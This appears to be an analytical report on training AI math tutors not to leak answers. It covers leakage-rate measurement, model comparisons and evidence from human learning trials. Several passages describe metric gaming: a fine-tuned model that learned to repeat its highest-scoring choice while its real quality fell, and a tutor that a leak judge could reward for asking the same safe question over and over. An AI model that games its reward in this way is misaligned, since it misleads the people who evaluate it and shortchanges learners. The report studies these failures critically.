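The leakage rate doesn't count cases where a tutor explains an answer the student already has, because the tutor hasn't revealed the answer. In one published exchange, a student has to say which of two sequences is arithmetic, one that adds 2 each time or one that doubles. The untrained model confirms the student's choice and explains the reason itself, so the student loses the chance to justify it. The trained tutor asks for the key difference between the sequences, and the student gives the explanation.

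Stating the criteria in the prompt raised the untrained model's score to 0.81, above the trained tutor's score under the plain prompt, and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from fourth place to first. Developers who know what to ask for can therefore get much of training's improvement on this measure through instructions. With only 100 sessions, differences of up to about 0.13 between two tutors could be noise, so the plain-prompt scores don't establish that EDUARDO is better than the Gemini models or Claude.

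These students all cooperate, so an audit should also include some who press for answers. Zhao and colleagues found, using adversarial simulated students, that tutors often reveal answers under such pressure. According to *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026), disclosure can also build up over several sessions that each look harmless, so a tutor that students will use repeatedly needs a check across sessions.

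### Comparing with the untrained model

A trained tutor's leakage rate is hard to interpret without the untrained model's rate under the same conditions. TutorRL-7B's rate of 82.8% is about 10 points below the untrained model's 92.9% in the same evaluation, which suggests a modest improvement. Comparing it with the untrained model's original 29.3% would instead suggest that training made leakage far worse.

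The EDUARDO results need this comparison too. The table shows the share of dialogues with a leak, with 95% confidence intervals, and the average number of tutor messages with visible content per dialogue. I calculated the message counts from the published dialogue lengths and shares of empty messages.

| Model size | Leakage before training | Leakage after training | Visible messages before | Visible messages after |
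|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 16.8% (13.6–20.2) | 30.6% (26.7–34.6) | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| 9B | 22.7% (19.0–26.3) | 25.3% (21.5–29.1) | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 14B | 97.8% (96.4–99.0) | 32.0% (27.9–36.0) | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 27B | 8.9% (6.5–11.5) | 9.3% (6.9–11.9) | 7.0 | 9.5 |

For comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 5.5% of dialogues (3.6% to 7.7%) and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6.9% (4.9% to 9.1%). The 27B tutor is close to them, while the smaller EDUARDO tutors leak roughly four to six times as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the dialogues, which could have biased the results in its favour.

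Only the 14B model shows a clear reduction in leakage. The 27B tutor's leakage rate was already low before training and did not change. The 14B model also belongs to an older generation of Qwen, so the table can't show that larger tutors leak less.

Private reasoning used up the word limit in 70% of the untrained 4B model's messages, which left nothing in them for a judge to reject, so the near doubling of measured leakage after training may not mean that training made the model leak more.

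Dividing the number of leaking dialogues by the number of visible messages gives a rough correction. For every 100 visible messages, the 4B model produced about 13 leaking dialogues before training and about 4 afterwards. The 9B model produced about 6 before and about 3 afterwards. By this measure, training reduced leakage in both models, but the measure understates leakage in long dialogues, because a tutor has less left to leak once the student has solved the problem.

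Raising the word limit until nearly every message reaches the student, and then measuring again, is better than discarding the dialogues in which the tutor exceeded the limit. Discarding them would be easier, but the tutor probably exceeds the limit most often on hard problems, so the remaining dialogues would cover unusually easy ones.

### What to state with a leakage rate

Two leakage rates are comparable only if their authors state:

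- which exact model they tested, including the penalty weight if they trained it with one
- what counts as a leak, particularly early mentions of the method, near-complete hints and worked analogous problems
- which model judged the dialogues, with what instructions, how many verdicts it gave, and whether it saw the correct answer
- how often the judge agreed with people, for each kind of leak
- the tutor's full instructions
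- which problems and which student they used, and whether the student pressed for answers
- the maximum dialogue length, the average number of visible tutor messages, and the shares of empty messages and cut-off dialogues
- whether the rate counts messages, dialogues or several sessions together, with the sample size and a confidence interval
- the untrained model's rate under the same conditions
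- how they scored the student's success, if they report a gain alongside the leakage

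## Whether withholding the answer helps human learners

Leakage penalties are based on the assumption that students learn less when a tutor tells them the answer. The studies that train tutors with these penalties do not test that assumption on people, so the evidence comes from experiments with chatbots, older research on hints, and classroom trials. This evidence gives good reason to stop students from getting answers on demand, but much less reason to ban full solutions entirely.

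### A chatbot that answered and one that gave hints

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. PNAS published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised, then took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

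The researchers varied only what students could use during the practice period. Control classes had just their books and notes. Other classes also had either GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints without the full solution. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Scores in the table are out of 1, and each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect.

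| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

Compared with students who had no AI, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% worse to 7% better. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm to exam scores but did not measurably improve them.

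A reward based on the tutored problem, like the practice score, would rank students who used GPT Tutor first and those who used books last, although the two groups did equally well on the exam. So a tutor that withholds answers can greatly improve students' success on the current problem without improving their success on later problems.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because GPT Tutor's prompt also contained correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. Students who used it may have done worse on the exam partly because its wrong answers misled them.

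Bastani and colleagues think copying is the main explanation for the exam loss. Students using GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Its logical errors lowered their practice scores but had no significant effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. That estimate is imprecise, though, and at the pessimistic end of its 95% interval, logical errors could account for most of the loss.

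GPT Tutor could also give more help than some leakage judges allow. It had to ask for the student's work first, but could then supply the next step if the student needed it. Its results therefore provide little evidence about tutors that withhold every key step.

### Clicking through to the last hint

Students looked for shortcuts long before chatbots. Older tutoring software often gives a sequence of hints ending with a bottom-out hint, which tells the student exactly what to do. LearnLab's *Clicking through hints* describes students who click through the earlier hints too fast to read them, then study the last one for a while and follow it.

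Many researchers have classed skipping to the final hint as help abuse. *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008) notes that Aleven and colleagues' model of help-seeking treats this behavior as undesirable, and that students who abuse help tend to learn less. Baker, Corbett and Koedinger tried to distinguish misuse that harms learning from misuse that doesn't. The correlation alone can't show that final hints cause harm, because struggling students may be more likely to skip to them.

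Shih and colleagues suggest that some of these students want a worked example. They analysed data from 39 students who used a geometry tutor whose final hints gave the answer, so that students only had to enter it. They used response times to estimate how long each student usually thought about a final hint, both before and after entering the answer.

Among 18 students using the ordinary version of the software, thinking time had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gain. Total time on the software had a correlation of only 0.23, so the result doesn't just reflect longer work. Among 19 students who also had to justify their answers by citing a theorem, the correlation for thinking time was 0.41.

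These samples are very small, with rough 95% intervals of 0.02 to 0.77 for the first group and −0.05 to 0.73 for the second. Conscientious students may also think longer and learn more for other reasons, although thinking time was almost uncorrelated with pre-test scores. The study suggests that students can learn from a revealed answer if they think about it. It doesn't show that they learn more than they would from a less complete hint, because every student had access to the final hints.

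### Worked examples for beginners

The worked-example effect is a stronger argument against a blanket penalty. Beginners often learn more from studying complete solutions than from solving the same problems themselves, as Sweller and Cooper argued for algebra in 1985. The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. A beginner searching for a method has to keep the goal, the current step and several possible moves in mind, which leaves little attention for understanding why the solution works. The advantage shrinks as students gain experience and can reverse once they know the method.

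A student who has never seen a problem like the one about m may not notice the shared part m² − 2m, however many questions the tutor asks. That student might learn more by reading the full solution, explaining why m² − 2m equals 7, and then solving the problem about r without help. A student who has already solved five such problems would gain little from reading another solution.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey that codes 88 tutoring studies, mentions a conversational tutor by Schmucker and colleagues. Students found it more engaging than reading, but it gave them no significant short-term learning advantage.

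### What a judge that rejects every full solution gets wrong

Such a judge treats a beginner who needs an example the same as a student who wants someone else to do the homework, so training discourages full solutions for both. The penalty may make the tutor worse for the beginner even if it makes it better for the other student.

Research on worked examples and final hints suggests that the judge should consider what the student already knows and what the student does with the solution. A developer could let the tutor give a full solution after a serious attempt rather than a quick guess, provided that the student then explains the solution and solves a new problem unaided. The judge could check the attempt and the explanation, and a near-transfer test could provide the new problem.

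Showing students a solution to a different problem is a safer exception, because they still have to solve the original one. Macina and colleagues' leakage rules don't rule this out, but the stricter rule in EduFair-Bench would forbid it, even though worked-example research supports this kind of help for beginners.

PEARL makes an exception to withholding the answer for students who have tried enough. However, the teachers who evaluated it only compared dialogues, so their preferences can't show whether the exception helps students learn.

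### Trials of tutors told to withhold answers

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform, tested LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. They report the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM's instructions were to ask short Socratic questions, and they included the line "Do not give the student the answer." A human tutor checked every message and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

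When students answered the first question in a unit incorrectly, 91 received a pre-written hint. The other 74 had a chat session, which the platform randomly assigned to a human tutor or to supervised LearnLM. All students then retried the same multiple-choice question and later moved on to the next topic.

| Support after the mistake | Correct on the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
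|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Supervised LearnLM | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic has a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it may be due to chance. Its 10-point lead over pre-written hints is much more certain, but smaller than its 27.6-point lead on the tutored problem. Some drop is natural because the next topic is different, but it is another reason not to treat success on the tutored problem as a measure of learning.

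No group had a tutor instructed to reveal answers, so the trial can't show how much withholding them contributed. It does show that a tutor instructed to withhold answers can be effective when people supervise it.

The supervision mattered because tutors changed 926 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. In 44.3% of those edits, or about one in nine of all drafts, they adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating students. One tutor said that students "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question. Another said LearnLM kept asking why an answer was right when the student already understood and wanted to leave.

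This partly supports Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' suspicion that LearnLM is too strict about leaks. But their simulated student gained very little from LearnLM 2.0, while a version of LearnLM apparently from the same generation did well in classrooms. The classroom version had human supervision and information about each student's misconception, so the contrast doesn't prove the simulation wrong, but it is a reason to be cautious about rejecting a tutor because of a low simulated gain.

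A larger trial began in April 2026, with 1,525 students at 10 UK schools over 12 weeks, according to Eedi's *Launched*. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) lists a standardised mathematics test as the trial's main outcome, which should measure lasting learning better than performance on the next question on the platform. Two of the four groups have AI tutors that differ in the information they have about the student, so this trial won't isolate the effect of withholding answers either. Eedi does not appear to have published results yet.

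Other trials compare whole tutoring packages. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises a physics experiment in which undergraduates had higher immediate learning gains with a carefully designed AI tutor than in active-learning classes. The tutor and the classes differed in many ways, so we can't tell from this result what effect any one rule about answers had.

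Nobody seems to have published a study of human learners using a tutor trained by reinforcement learning with a leakage penalty. The closest case that Adak and colleagues describe is a five-month high-school deployment by Chung and colleagues. Students whose practice problems adapted to them did better on an unassisted final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. But Chung and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the problems, not the tutor's messages.

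### What a simulated student's success can show

Simulated dialogues can show how a tutor behaves towards a particular student model, including how often it leaks answers and whether a new reward makes it leak more. They can also show whether the text of a dialogue helps the student model solve a problem, but they don't show whether a person would learn from the tutor.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their method with real students, and recommend safeguards and user testing before deployment. Macina and colleagues call simulated gain "a weak instrument for ranking tutors". In their tests, Qwen3-14B leaked the answer in almost every dialogue and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did, but their gains were nearly the same (0.19 and 0.21). They treat transfer to human learners as a separate question and examine it only with benchmarks.

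The simulated student has no lasting memory. It takes the test immediately and can read the text of the conversation while doing so, so its success doesn't show what a person would remember a week later. Hiding the tutor's messages doesn't change this, because the student can still read everything it wrote itself.

Llama-3.1-8B also lacks human working memory, whose limits are the usual explanation for why beginners benefit from worked examples. It probably isn't a beginner either, since it has likely seen many algebra solutions in training. It may fail because it makes mistakes or picks the wrong method, not because the method is new to it. A tutor that learns from this student when to withhold a solution could therefore withhold solutions at the wrong times when teaching people.

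The simulated student also never tires or gives up, as people do. It answers the tutor's tenth question as readily as the first, so the reward includes no penalty for frustrating it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI assistance improved performance on the task at hand but reduced persistence and performance on later tasks done without it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials with elementary-school pupils in which nearly half of those who had an AI literacy platform without a human tutor never used it. A developer could add a simulated student that sometimes quits, but would need data from real students to decide when it should.

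Asking students to rate the tutor doesn't solve the problem. In the Turkish experiment, students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and students with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. But expert ratings can catch faults that an automatic score misses. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) fine-tuned a model to improve its score for adapting activities to learners. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, while blind ratings by 31 trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03, because the model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choice. Similarly, a judge that checks each message separately for leaks could reward a tutor for repeating the same safe question.

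Only a test of what students can do alone after tutoring would show whether the penalty helps them learn. *StudentBench* (2026), which found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, offers a practical format. Students take a test, spend an hour with a randomly assigned tutor, and then answer different questions that the tutor has never seen. A developer could use this format to compare three tutors: one trained with the penalty, one trained without it, and one that may show a full solution after the student makes a serious attempt. The developer could then test the students again some weeks later.

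*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) estimates that GPT Base lowered exam scores by 0.19 standard deviations. The experiment would need about 440 students in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, or fewer if pre-test scores predict the final results well.
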